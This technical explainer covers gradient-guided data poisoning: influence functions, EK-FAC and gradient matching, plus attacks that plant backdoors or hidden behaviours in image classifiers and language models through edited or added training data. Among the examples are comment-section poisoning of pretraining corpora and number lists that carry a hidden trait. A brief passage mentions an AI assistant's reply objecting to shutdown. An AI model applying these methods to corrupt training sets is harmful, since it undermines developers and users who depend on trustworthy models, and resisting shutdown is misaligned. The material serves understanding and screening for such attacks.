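# Gradient-guided data poisoning: how it works, how much data it needs, and how training sets are screened for it

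## Training data, gradients and what the attacker can reach

Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked software that generated signatures for computer worms. The subject has grown since, largely because developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now scrape much of their training data from the public web, and firms that adapt those models often download datasets that nobody has vetted.

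An attacker can often poison a model without any mathematics, by writing examples of the wanted behaviour and getting them into the training set. Gradient-guided poisoning takes more work. The attacker obtains a model whose internals they can inspect, calculates how individual training examples would change its parameters, and alters a few examples to steer that change in a chosen direction. To judge either threat, one first needs to understand how a training example changes a model.

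### How one example moves a model

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is on the training data, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. The gradient gives the direction in which changing the parameters slightly raises the loss fastest, so each training step goes in the opposite direction.

Take a model with a single parameter w, which predicts y by multiplying x by w. Let w start at 1, and let the only training example be x = 2 with the correct answer, or label, y = 6. The model predicts 2. With squared error as the loss:

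loss = (wx − y)² = (2 − 6)² = 16

gradient = 2x(wx − y) = 2 · 2 · (−4) = −16

The negative sign means that raising w lowers the loss. Training multiplies the gradient by a small step size, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from w, which moves w from 1 to 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Repeated steps bring w to 3, where the prediction is correct. Training a language model works the same way but with billions of parameters, and the gradient is a list with one entry for each.

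Suppose an attacker changes x from 2 to 2.2 and leaves the label alone. The gradient becomes −16.72, and the first step takes w to 1.836 instead of 1.8. Anyone who knows w can predict this shift, because at the starting point the gradient changes by about −4 for each unit of x. A change of 0.2 should therefore shift the gradient by about −0.8 (the true shift is −0.72). Gradient-guided poisoning uses this calculation. The edit pushes w further up on the first step, but if training continues on the edited example, w settles at about 2.73, below the 3 it would otherwise have reached. An edit's predicted effect on the next step can therefore differ, even in sign, from its effect over a full training run.

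### Three aims

The oldest aim of data poisoning is to lower a model's general accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which the attacker sent spam containing long runs of words typical of legitimate mail. A filter trained on this spam began to block legitimate messages. This kind of poisoning tends to be noticed because standard accuracy measures fall sharply.

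Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on chosen, unmodified inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged. An attacker who controls the labels can do this crudely by inserting a few mislabeled examples. Research has therefore concentrated on clean-label poison, in which each label still looks correct to a person. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as a realistic case where the attacker doesn't control the labels, since anyone may submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the label. The chosen inputs can also be a whole family of requests. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) made language models insert a particular year, animal, place or name into their answers to one kind of creative-writing task.

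A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. In the first published version, from 2017, a small patch on an image made the classifier give the label the attacker had chosen. To use such a backdoor, an attacker must control some of the training data and later get the patch into the input. Triggers for language models can be much less conspicuous. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes some that consist of a sentence structure or a writing style, which an ordinary user could presumably supply by accident.

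Overall accuracy is a reasonable test for the first aim but a poor one for the other two. Sun and colleagues' poisoned models differed from the originals by an average of one percentage point on three standard benchmarks.

### Access to the data, and when

An assessor should begin with what an outsider could do to the data. The attacker in Sun and colleagues' experiments can only add examples. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes an attacker who can edit documents already in the set but cannot control their order or any later training. Some datasets consist of a list of web addresses, so an attacker can edit their documents by buying lapsed domains on the list and replacing the content there.

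*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers an even weaker attacker, who has no access to the training data or the model and can only post public comments on other people's web pages. The researchers simulated the postings on stored copies of crawled pages. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages, the software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to clean web text. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. Graf and colleagues note that this exceeds Wikipedia's share of documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus (0.067%), though the comparison assumes an attacker who tries every page in the crawl. Text placed in programmatic advertisements never reached the extracted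 text.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns from general text, up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning then adapts the model with a far smaller set, sometimes only a thousand examples. Poison in the pretraining data has to survive whatever training follows. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean instructions, the smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the poison's effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. Poison in a fine-tuning set is followed by less clean training, but it has fewer clean examples to hide among.

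### What open weights give away

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the target model, the model that learns from the poisoned data. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the parameters and the training data. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read replies. Most realistic cases fall between the two. For example, the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who has the pretrained model but has not seen the fine-tuning data. Any organisation that fine-tunes a public model is exposed to this kind of attacker, who can download the same starting parameters.

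Calculating the gradient requires those parameters, also called weights. In the toy example, nobody could have worked out the figure of −16 without knowing w. An interface that returns only text doesn't show how the model's loss would change if one of its parameters changed. Some interfaces also return log probabilities, the model's scores for the words it produced. Developers compute the loss from such scores, but the scores still don't provide the gradient over the parameters. With open weights, anyone with adequate hardware can compute that gradient for any example.

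An attacker can still try to poison a closed model by calculating gradients on a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for the target, and hoping that the resulting poison also works on the target. Rosser and colleagues assume that the attacker has such a surrogate and a representative sample of the training data. How likely the poison is to transfer depends on how similar the two models are and how the developer trains the target. Published results probably overstate how well these attacks work, since many papers assume that the attacker knows the target's training procedure, as Fendley and colleagues observe.

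Secrecy about weights does nothing against an attacker who never needed gradients. The attackers in *PoisonForge* and in the comment-posting study do not.

### Why a count alone says little

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training set. The poison fraction is that number divided by the size of the whole set, and the attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the target model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour:

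poison fraction = poisoned examples / all training examples

attack success rate = test cases showing the behaviour / all test cases

Some researchers measure the poisoned fraction in tokens instead of examples, which can change it a good deal. Sun and colleagues added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, about 1% of examples, but in a representative case the poisoned answers were long and made up 1.8% of the tokens.

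One hundred poisoned examples could be a tenth of a small fine-tuning set or 0.00001% of a billion-document corpus. But the fraction alone does not determine whether an attack works. Graf and colleagues cite experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. Poisoned examples also may not show the behaviour they are meant to teach. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that all contained a certain first name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists and tested whether it answered ordinary questions in German when that name appeared. In a second experiment, the poison was a set of archaic bird names and the target behaviour was a nineteenth-century persona.

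| Experiment | Poison count | Training set | Poison fraction | Rate without poison | Rate with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosser and colleagues, wrong image class | 100 | 45,000 | 0.22% | 10% | 37% |
| Sun and colleagues, chosen content in poems | 10 | 1,010 | 1% | 0%, on unrelated tasks | 39% on average, 92% at most |
| Clarke and colleagues, German | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, with clean lists added | 5,000 | 105,000 | 4.8% | 0% | 72% |
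| Clarke and colleagues, persona | 100 | 20,600 | 0.5% | under 5% | 7.7% |
| Same, with more poison | 600 | 20,600 | 2.9% | under 5% | 77.3% |

The same 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect alone but a large effect when mixed with 100,000 clean ones. The extra training steps do not explain the difference, because training for just as long on the poisoned examples alone still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model link the hidden trait to the name because most of the data then lacks both. When every example contains the name, training gives the model no incentive to tie the trait to the name in particular. The pattern did not always hold, since a second model trained on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones answered in German 74% of the time in one run. Even so, an assessor who trains a model only on the suspect examples and sees nothing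 odd has not shown that they are harmless.

The column for the success rate without poison often changes how a result should be read. Rosser and colleagues tried each of 200 test images with all ten possible classes as the target, so the unpoisoned model's prediction would match the target one time in ten, and the poison accounts for 27 of the 37 percentage points. The correction is harder to make for *PoisonForge*. Sun and colleagues checked that, before fine-tuning, their models never mentioned the chosen content on unrelated tasks. But the attack's success is measured on poems, many of which mention an animal even without poisoning, and some configurations count any animal on a list as a success.

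Even a well-measured success rate depends on the test conditions. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of backdoor and targeted poisoning in which success varied substantially with the training procedure, model architecture and dataset. In Sun and colleagues' row, the average and maximum differ because of the choice of model, the kind of content and how often each poisoned example repeated that content.

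### Explicit and gradient-guided poison

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to label one particular photograph of a car as a ship. With explicit poison, the attacker demonstrates this behaviour by adding copies of the photograph labelled "ship" to the training data. Gradient-guided poison need not contain the photograph. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a change to one training example would change the trained model. Rosser and colleagues used them to pick 100 existing images, then altered the pixels slightly in the direction given by the gradients.

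Explicit poison gives data screeners something to look for. Sun and colleagues call their poisoned examples indistinguishable from benign ones, but this seems overstated, because in some configurations the chosen word appears in capital letters, five times in one answer. Slightly altered images of other things give screeners no such clue. Rosser and colleagues suggest that poison like theirs may also get past filters that look for toxic or improbable text.

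To disguise the poison, the attacker needs a surrogate model, a sample of the data and a lot of computation, and the effect so far is weaker than that of explicit poison. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which studies edits to influential training examples, describes *Infusion* as producing reliable changes only for images, with effects on transformers (the architecture behind most language models) and language models that shrink as training goes on. Explicit poison is the better-documented danger to language models' training sets today.

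Poison can also hide the behaviour without using gradients. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, another model wrote the number lists while under an instruction that does not appear in them. Nobody optimised the lists, and they contained no German. A reviewer who read all 5,000 would have found integers in the requested format.

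## Estimating which training examples move a behaviour, and editing them

An attacker who plans to edit a few existing training examples has to decide which ones to edit and how. Testing every possible edit by retraining the model is impractical, because 45,000 small photographs of the kind used in these experiments contain about 138 million pixel values, and each test requires a training run. Influence functions estimate the effect of an edit without retraining. Statisticians developed them from the 1970s onwards, mostly on small datasets (24 observations in one case), and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to deep learning.

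### The influence of one example

According to *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), the different versions of the method aim to forecast how a prediction changes when the weight of one training example changes. The derivation starts from that change in weight.

θ is the list of a model's parameters after training, n is the number of training examples, and L(z, θ) is the loss on one example z. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the n examples as small as possible. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, since otherwise another small step would reduce the loss further.

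Adding ε · L(z, θ) to the average, where ε is a small number, gives z a little more weight. The old parameters no longer minimize the loss, because the added term leaves a slope of ε∇L(z, θ) there (∇ stands for the gradient). The parameters have to move until the slope is zero again.

How far they must move depends on the curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters change. For a single parameter the curvature is one number, the second derivative. For p parameters it is a table of p × p numbers, the Hessian H, because moving any one parameter can change the gradient for all the others. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δθ changes the gradient by about HΔθ, and this has to cancel the new slope:

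HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Setting ε to 1/n adds a second copy of z to the training set, and setting it to −1/n removes z.

Attackers care about what the model does, and its parameters matter to them only as a means to that. Let f(θ) be any number that measures the behaviour and varies smoothly with the parameters, such as the log probability that a classifier gives to "ship" for one photograph of a car. The gradient ∇f shows how f responds to each parameter. Multiplying it by the shift in the parameters gives the influence of z on the behaviour, per unit of added weight:

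influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The raised T means the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products summed. If the result is positive, giving z more weight raises f.

Without the inverse Hessian, the formula would only compare two gradients, and an example would count as influential if one training step on it raised or lowered f. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. A single example can move the parameters far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply, because moving them there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. When Koh and Liang left out this factor for a classifier that separated handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help the model classify it correctly, although many of those images made the model worse at it.

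For a given behaviour, the product ∇fᵀH⁻¹ is the same for every training example, so an attacker computes it once and multiplies it by each example's gradient. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, count this among the method's main advantages over retraining.

### From a change of weight to an edit

Editing an example z into z′ amounts to removing z and adding z′. Applying the formula to both halves gives the shift in the parameters:

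Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z′, θ) − ∇L(z, θ)]

(Koh and Liang print one line of this derivation with the opposite sign, though the formulas they go on to use have the right one.)

Suppose the edit adds a small amount δ to the input x, for example by brightening some pixels. The difference in brackets is then roughly [∇ₓ∇L(z, θ)] δ, where the new bracket is a table of how the gradient for each parameter responds to each pixel. In the earlier one-parameter model, this table had a single entry: the −4 by which the gradient changed per unit of x. The effect on the behaviour follows:

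change in f ≈ −(1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ₓ∇L(z, θ)] δ

Everything to the left of δ gives one number per pixel. Its sign shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel raises f, and its size shows by how much. The attacker moves the pixels in the favourable direction, recalculates and repeats, pulling the image back whenever the total edit exceeds a set limit. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

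Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts. Koh and Liang point out that the first version of the formula still applies, since it compares two complete examples and doesn't require the difference between them to be small. It can score a proposed rewording but gives no direction for finding one.

### Exact for an average

An average is the simplest model to which all this applies. Take 1,000 numbers and a model with a single parameter θ, whose loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ equals the mean. The gradient for one number is θ − x, and the curvature is 1. If the behaviour of interest is the mean itself, ∇f is also 1. Moving one of the numbers up by 5 changes its gradient by −5, so the formula gives

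change in the mean = −(1/1,000) · 1 · 1 · (−5) = 0.005

Moving two of the 1,000 numbers, a poison fraction of 0.2%, raises the total by 10 and therefore the mean by 10/1,000, or 0.01.

The estimate would be just as exact if the two numbers moved by five million, because the curvature of this loss is the same everywhere and editing a number doesn't change it. The effects of separate edits also add up, so an attacker could plan each edit without considering the others.

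The formula is slightly off when one of the 1,000 numbers is removed. If that number lies 500 above the mean, the formula predicts that the mean will fall by 0.5, but it actually falls by 500/999, or about 0.5005, because the formula still uses the curvature for 1,000 numbers when only 999 remain.

The influence formula has a larger error for the earlier model that predicts y as w times x. Changing that model's only training example from x = 2 to x = 2.2 lowered the final w from 3 to 2.73. The formula predicts the right direction but too large a shift. At w = 3 the curvature is 2x² = 8 and the gradient of the edited example is 2.64, so the predicted shift is −2.64/8 = −0.33 and the predicted w is 2.67. The error arises because the edit raised the curvature from 8 to 9.68, and dividing by 9.68 gives the correct answer. Having only one training example exaggerates the error, since the edit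 changed the entire dataset. Among 1,000 examples of similar size, a single edit would barely change the average curvature.

### Approximate in a deep network

A deep network breaks more of the assumptions. The curvature of its loss changes as the parameters move, even when the data stay the same. The loss has many minima, so two training runs from different starting points end with different parameters. Developers usually stop training before the model reaches any minimum.

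Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much this matters. For each model, they chose 20 random training examples and retrained with each one deleted in turn. The influence estimates agreed with the retrained models for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, but not for five neural networks that classified handwritten digits. When the researchers retrained those networks from scratch, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. A correlation based on 20 deletions is noisy, but no value in that range would help an attacker much.

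The estimates did match a different kind of retraining, in which Bae and colleagues started from the trained parameters and penalised the model for moving far from them and for changing its predictions on the training data. The correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99. Influence functions therefore seem to predict how a trained model adjusts locally to a change in its data. Bae and colleagues compare part of this to taking a limited number of further training steps.

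Koh and Liang earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 for a neural network that had not finished training. Their result is more consistent with the later finding than it first appears, because they too restarted from the trained parameters instead of from scratch, and they compared only the 100 most influential examples in a network of just 2,616 parameters.

Influence functions are least accurate at predicting what happens when a developer trains a new model from scratch on edited data. They are better suited to cases where someone downloads a public model and fine-tunes it briefly. A practical attack would probably edit many examples at once, and Bae and colleagues found that the error from treating the model's response as linear grew sharply as they removed more examples.

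### What EK-FAC approximates

Computing the inverse Hessian also takes a lot of memory and computation. A model with 8 million parameters, tiny by current standards, has a Hessian with 64 trillion entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 256 terabytes, and the matrix would still have to be inverted.

Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by starting with a guess at H⁻¹ times a given list of numbers and correcting the guess repeatedly. Each correction takes about as much computation as a gradient calculation. Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of corrections. Before their work, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to had 300 million parameters.

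Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It starts by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters near their current values. In a partly trained network, the loss can curve downwards in some directions, along which the parameters have no new minimum to settle at. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no downward curvature, and adding a small constant (the damping) ensures that no direction is completely flat.

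EK-FAC then ignores any interaction between parameters in different layers, which leaves one block of the table per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of a signal entering the layer and an error signal coming back from its outputs. EK-FAC assumes these two signals are statistically independent, so each block splits into two much smaller tables, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full block has about 69 billion entries, while the two tables have about half a million between them.

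The split also gives a set of directions in which the curvature can be measured separately. K-FAC, an older method, calculates the curvature in each direction from the product of the two tables. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature in each one from the data, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence. Inverting the result then only requires dividing by the curvature in each direction plus the damping.

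Grosse and colleagues used this method to calculate influences in language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The estimates were about as accurate as those from the older methods and took far less time. But they measured accuracy against the modified retraining procedure of Bae and colleagues, so the result does not show that EK-FAC predicts what a developer's own training run would do. The calculation also covered only some of the parameters and left out the attention layers, which a transformer uses to relate words to one another.

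Later work gives reasons to doubt influence estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites several studies of large language models in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. *Delta-Influence* reports that EK-FAC often fails to trace a poisoned model's abnormal behaviour to the examples that caused it. The elaborate treatment of curvature may also be unnecessary. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found that simple first-order approximations matched or outperformed standard influence functions at finding the data behind unintended behaviour, and ran more than 20 times as fast. If the same held for editing data, an attack would need much less computation than published experiments suggest.

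### The first attack, on dogs and fish

In their 2017 paper, Koh and Liang used the formula for edited examples to poison an image classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. To build the classifier, they took a network already trained on a large image collection and trained only its last layer on 900 images of each animal.

A frozen network always converts a given image into the same features, and training the last layer on those features is equivalent to logistic regression. The attack therefore took place in the setting where influence estimates are known to be accurate, which affects how far the result extends.

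The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these, Koh and Liang tried to make it fail by altering training images slightly and retraining as they went:

| Training images edited | Poison fraction | Test images that changed class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,800 | 0.06% | 57% |
| 2 of 1,800 | 0.11% | 77% |
| 10 of 1,800 | 0.56% | all but one of 591 |

Each test image had its own edited training set, so the table describes 591 separate attacks at each level, and no single poisoned dataset misled the model about 57% of the images. In another experiment, Koh and Liang aimed one edit at 30 photographs of the same dog, and the prediction changed for 16 of them. The training image they edited showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image. Such an image has a high loss and so tends to have a large gradient, which makes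 it useful to edit.

The edits were too small to see, and every altered image still rounded to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. Saving it as an ordinary 8-bit image file would therefore have erased the edit, so the attack would have failed if the attacker could only upload such files. The experiment shows how sensitive a classifier can be to tiny changes in its training data, but it was some way from a usable attack. Koh and Liang expected attacks to become harder as the number of training examples grew.

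Biggio and colleagues had already published a mathematically equivalent gradient-guided attack on a simpler type of classifier in 2012, but it needed edits that a person would notice.

### Infusion on photographs

In *Infusion*, Rosser and colleagues extended the dog-and-fish attack to ten classes and edited 100 images at once. They used 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which is less exact than the earlier method, and trained the network a little further instead of keeping it frozen.

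The attacker first trains a surrogate model and chooses a measure f of the wanted behaviour, in this case the probability of a chosen class for one test image. The attacker then uses EK-FAC to estimate each training example's influence on f, selects examples based on these estimates, and edits them using projected gradient descent. Finally, Rosser and colleagues reran the last part of the model's training on the edited set and measured f again.

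Ending with a short retraining suits the method because influence functions predict local adjustments to a trained model well. A short retraining is also easier for the attacker than a full training run on the edited data would be, and the effect shrank when Rosser and colleagues retrained for longer.

Under those conditions, the attack raised the probability of the target class in all 2,000 trials, by 23 percentage points on average. But the target class ended as the top prediction in only 37% of trials, and these include some of the 200 in which it was on top from the start. If it stayed on top in all 200, the attack changed the prediction to the target in about 550 of the other 1,800, or roughly 30%.

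Rosser and colleagues also tried inserting mislabelled copies of the test image. They describe the 100 edited images as competitive with a small number of such copies. Each edited image therefore has far less effect than a mislabelled copy, and an attacker who could add unchecked examples would have little reason to use gradients.

Random noise is the other natural baseline, since an attacker could add it without calculating anything. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each can change by the same small amount, their effects add up when they all follow the gradient and mostly cancel when they change at random. When the pixels matter about equally, the guided edit has about √3,072, or 55, times the typical effect of a random one. Over 100 images the ratio grows to about 550. Random noise should also lower the target's probability about as often as it raises it, so it is unlikely to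 explain 2,000 rises in 2,000 trials.

That argument covers only the first-order effect. Strong noise also degrades images, and degrading those that train the model to reject the target class could help the attacker in every trial. Some of the attack's success could therefore come from which images were edited rather than from the direction of the edits.

### Ciphers and stories

The results for text were much weaker. Rosser and colleagues first trained a small transformer on Caesar ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They then tried to make the model apply one shift when the prompt asked for another. They edited 100 of 30,000 training examples, or 0.33% (the paper gives 0.03%). They tested every pair of shifts for alphabets of 26 and 29 letters, in 1,517 experiments.

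The edits often made the target shift more likely but rarely changed the model's answer. In one case with the 29-letter alphabet, the prompt specified a shift of 16 and the target was 9. Of all the wrong shifts, 9 gained the most probability, but the model remained confident in 16.

With 26 letters, the attack worked better when the requested and target shifts differed by an even number, which shares the factor 2 with 26. With an alphabet of 29, which is prime, no difference shares a factor with the alphabet size, and success was lower throughout. Other researchers have found that transformers trained on this type of arithmetic often represent numbers as positions around a circle. Rosser and colleagues hypothesise that the edits exploit the repeating patterns in that representation.

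Their largest experiment used a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million simple stories. The aim was to make the model predict one animal wherever it would normally predict another, such as "cat" in place of "bee". The measure f was the log probability of the target animal minus that of the correct one, summed over every place in a set of held-out stories where the correct animal appeared. Using ten animals in each role gave 100 experiments, 90 of which paired two different animals.

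Rosser and colleagues used gradients to search for word changes by temporarily replacing each token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. The weights can change gradually, and at the end the token with the largest weight replaces the mixture. This gives the search a direction, which the influence formula alone does not provide for text, but replacing the mixture with a single token adds another approximation.

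The researchers edited the 100 stories with the most negative influence on f, those that worked most strongly against the behaviour, and reran the last 1,000 training steps. The results were as follows:

- The measure f rose in most of the 90 experiments, by 42 on average, but the spread between experiments was almost as large (a standard figure of ±39.9). Because f is a sum over many positions, a rise of 42 can mean a very small change at each.
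- The target animal gained more probability than the eight animals that played no part, a difference too consistent to be chance but modest in size.
- The target overtook the correct animal at about 0.1% of positions.

Even the last figure is generous, because the target could rank above the correct animal and still not be the model's top prediction.

Rosser and colleagues give the poison fraction as 0.16%, which is 100 edited stories out of the 64,000 in the final stretch of training. As a share of the full collection, it is only 0.005%. All the edited stories fell within that final stretch. *Infusion* assumes an attacker who cannot control the order of the data, and such an attacker could not count on this favourable timing.

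The edits were also substantial, replacing about 19 tokens per story, or one in ten, and the procedure did not require the new text to read naturally. The suggestion that this kind of poison could pass a filter for improbable examples is plausible for photographs but doubtful for these stories.

Some of the replacements made at least partial sense. In an experiment meant to turn "bee" into "cat", the procedure deleted the word "cat" and inserted "bee" and "hive". A person trying to promote "cat" would be unlikely to do that, but the inserted words may surround the remaining mentions of cats with language about bees, so that the model learns to predict "cat" in that context. Grosse and colleagues found that a training text has significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt come before phrases related to the answer, which would make such placement important. This explanation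 is still a guess about a single example.

### Why it may only amplify

Rosser and colleagues conclude that their method works best at amplifying what a model has already learned. Their main evidence is that, in the cipher experiments, the attack raised a target shift's probability most where the model already gave that shift a higher probability. The correlation between the initial loss on the target and the change in that loss was 0.36 for the 26-letter alphabet and 0.65 for the 29-letter one. Chance would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a high loss has more room to fall. However, the initial loss accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the first case and 42% in the second.

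The mathematics gives a reason to expect this, because an influence function describes small movements around the current parameters. If such a movement is enough to bring out a behaviour, the estimate can find the edits that produce it. The estimate does not hold for behaviours that require the model to develop new internal mechanisms, and Grosse and colleagues expected their method to miss such changes. Explicit poison does not have this limit, because an example that demonstrates the behaviour keeps pushing the model towards it throughout training, however much the parameters have changed.

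The language results do not isolate this cause, because the story experiments also used a larger model and more data than the photograph experiments, had less accurate influence estimates, and worked with words instead of pixels. Rosser and colleagues name all of these as likely reasons for the weaker effect. Separating them would require holding the model and data fixed and varying only how likely the target behaviour was at the start. The cipher experiments come closest to that.

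If the amplification account is right, the behaviours most at risk are those a model already shows occasionally. Pretrained language models have learned many behaviours, including unwanted ones. Rosser and colleagues suggest that attacks like theirs could bring out such behaviours or help them survive safety training, but they have not demonstrated either effect. They also state that there is no good evidence that current attacks would survive full pretraining or the training that follows it.

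Larger models could change the attacker's task in two opposing ways. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on a typical behaviour was spread over many training texts, so an attacker would have to edit more documents. But they also looked for the training texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts shared strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts included a scene with a lonely ship's computer and another about a man dying of thirst in a desert. They shared almost no wording with the reply, so a search for its key words would not have found them.

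## Matching the gradient of a target behaviour

Influence functions are poor at predicting what happens when a developer trains a new model from scratch, so an attacker who expects the developer to do that needs another method. Researchers have tried several since 2018. One of them, gradient matching, made attacks on models trained from scratch work on a full-sized image dataset.

### The two-level problem

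The attacker edits the data first and the developer trains on it afterwards. Let Δ stand for the edits and θ(Δ) for the parameters that training produces from the edited data. The attacker's loss measures how far the model is from the wanted behaviour. If the aim is to have one photograph of an otter classified as a dog, it is the ordinary loss on that photograph with the label "dog". The attacker's problem then has two levels:

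choose Δ to minimise: attacker's loss at θ(Δ)

where θ(Δ) minimises: training loss on the edited data

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) adds limits on how many images the attacker may edit and how much each pixel's value may change.

For very simple models, an attacker can solve this exactly. The earlier model predicts y as w times x. If its only training example has the label 6, training always ends at w = 6/x, so an attacker who wants w to be 2.5 sets x to 2.4. Researchers have also solved the two-level problem directly for logistic regression and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

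No such formula links a deep network's data to its final parameters. The only sure way to evaluate a set of edits is to train a model on it, and each improvement to the edits requires another training run. An attacker can instead improve the edits by differentiating through the training calculation, but for years this was practical only for very small networks. Attackers therefore needed a substitute for the training run that took less computation.

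### Feature collision

An attacker can craft poisoned data while ignoring the training process almost entirely. The last layer of an image classifier draws boundaries between classes in the space of features, which are numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attack called feature collision, which exploits this.

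The attacker starts from an ordinary picture of a dog and alters it slightly until the network computes nearly the same features for it as for the otter. The altered picture still looks like a dog, so its label is correct. The attacker looks for the picture that minimises

pixel distance from the dog + μ × feature distance from the otter

where the number μ sets the balance between the two. A model trained on clean data would take the altered picture for an otter. When the developer trains on it with the label "dog", the boundary has to shift to put it on the dog side. The real otter photograph lies almost at the same point, so the boundary is likely to move past it as well.

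The attack depends on the network's features staying the same after the attacker crafts the poison. They stay the same if the developer downloads a pretrained network and trains only its last layer, as in Koh and Liang's experiment on dogs and fish. If the whole network is trained from scratch, the features change during training, and the two images' features can become less similar. A different network also computes different features for the same picture. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this problem by crafting the poison against several networks at once and rescaling the feature distances so that no single network dominates.

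### Simulating a few training steps

MetaPoison, which Huang and colleagues published in 2020, brings training back in, though only a little of it. The attacker takes a partly trained surrogate model with parameters θ and simulates the developer's next step on a batch that includes the poison:

θ′ = θ − α × (training gradient at θ)

Here α is the step size. The attacker then measures the attacker's loss at θ′. Because θ′ depends on the poisoned images through a short formula, the attacker can work out how each pixel affects that loss and adjust the pixels accordingly. Researchers call this unrolling the training steps.

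Two simulated steps are weak evidence of how a run of many thousands will go. To compensate, MetaPoison averages over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, so that the poison has some effect throughout the developer's training run. According to Geiping and colleagues, this was the first attack of its kind to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They estimate that it required about 8,900 epochs, or passes through the training set. Their target models trained for 40 epochs, so making one set of poison took as much computation as about 220 full training runs.

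### Matching directions

Much of that cost is avoidable. When α is small, the attacker's loss after one simulated step is approximately

attacker's loss at θ − α × (attacker's gradient · training gradient)

where the dot stands for the same product of two lists as in the influence formula. Clean examples contribute to the training gradient too, but their contribution does not depend on the edits. The attacker can ignore them and make the poison's own gradient point the same way as the gradient of the attacker's loss.

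Geiping and colleagues reach the same idea from the most obvious attack, which is to add the otter photograph with the label "dog". Every training step on that example would lower the attacker's loss directly. An attacker who cannot add it can still imitate it, by altering genuine dog pictures until training on them moves the parameters in the same direction. With g for the gradient of the attacker's loss and p for the summed gradients of the poisoned images, the attacker minimises

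mismatch = 1 − (g · p) / (|g| |p|)

The bars stand for the length of a gradient. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between g and p, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Only the sum of the images' gradients has to match, so no single image's gradient has to match on its own.

The method uses cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length, because the length changes so much during training that no fixed set of images could match it at every stage. However, Geiping and colleagues found that matching both length and direction worked better in small, narrow networks.

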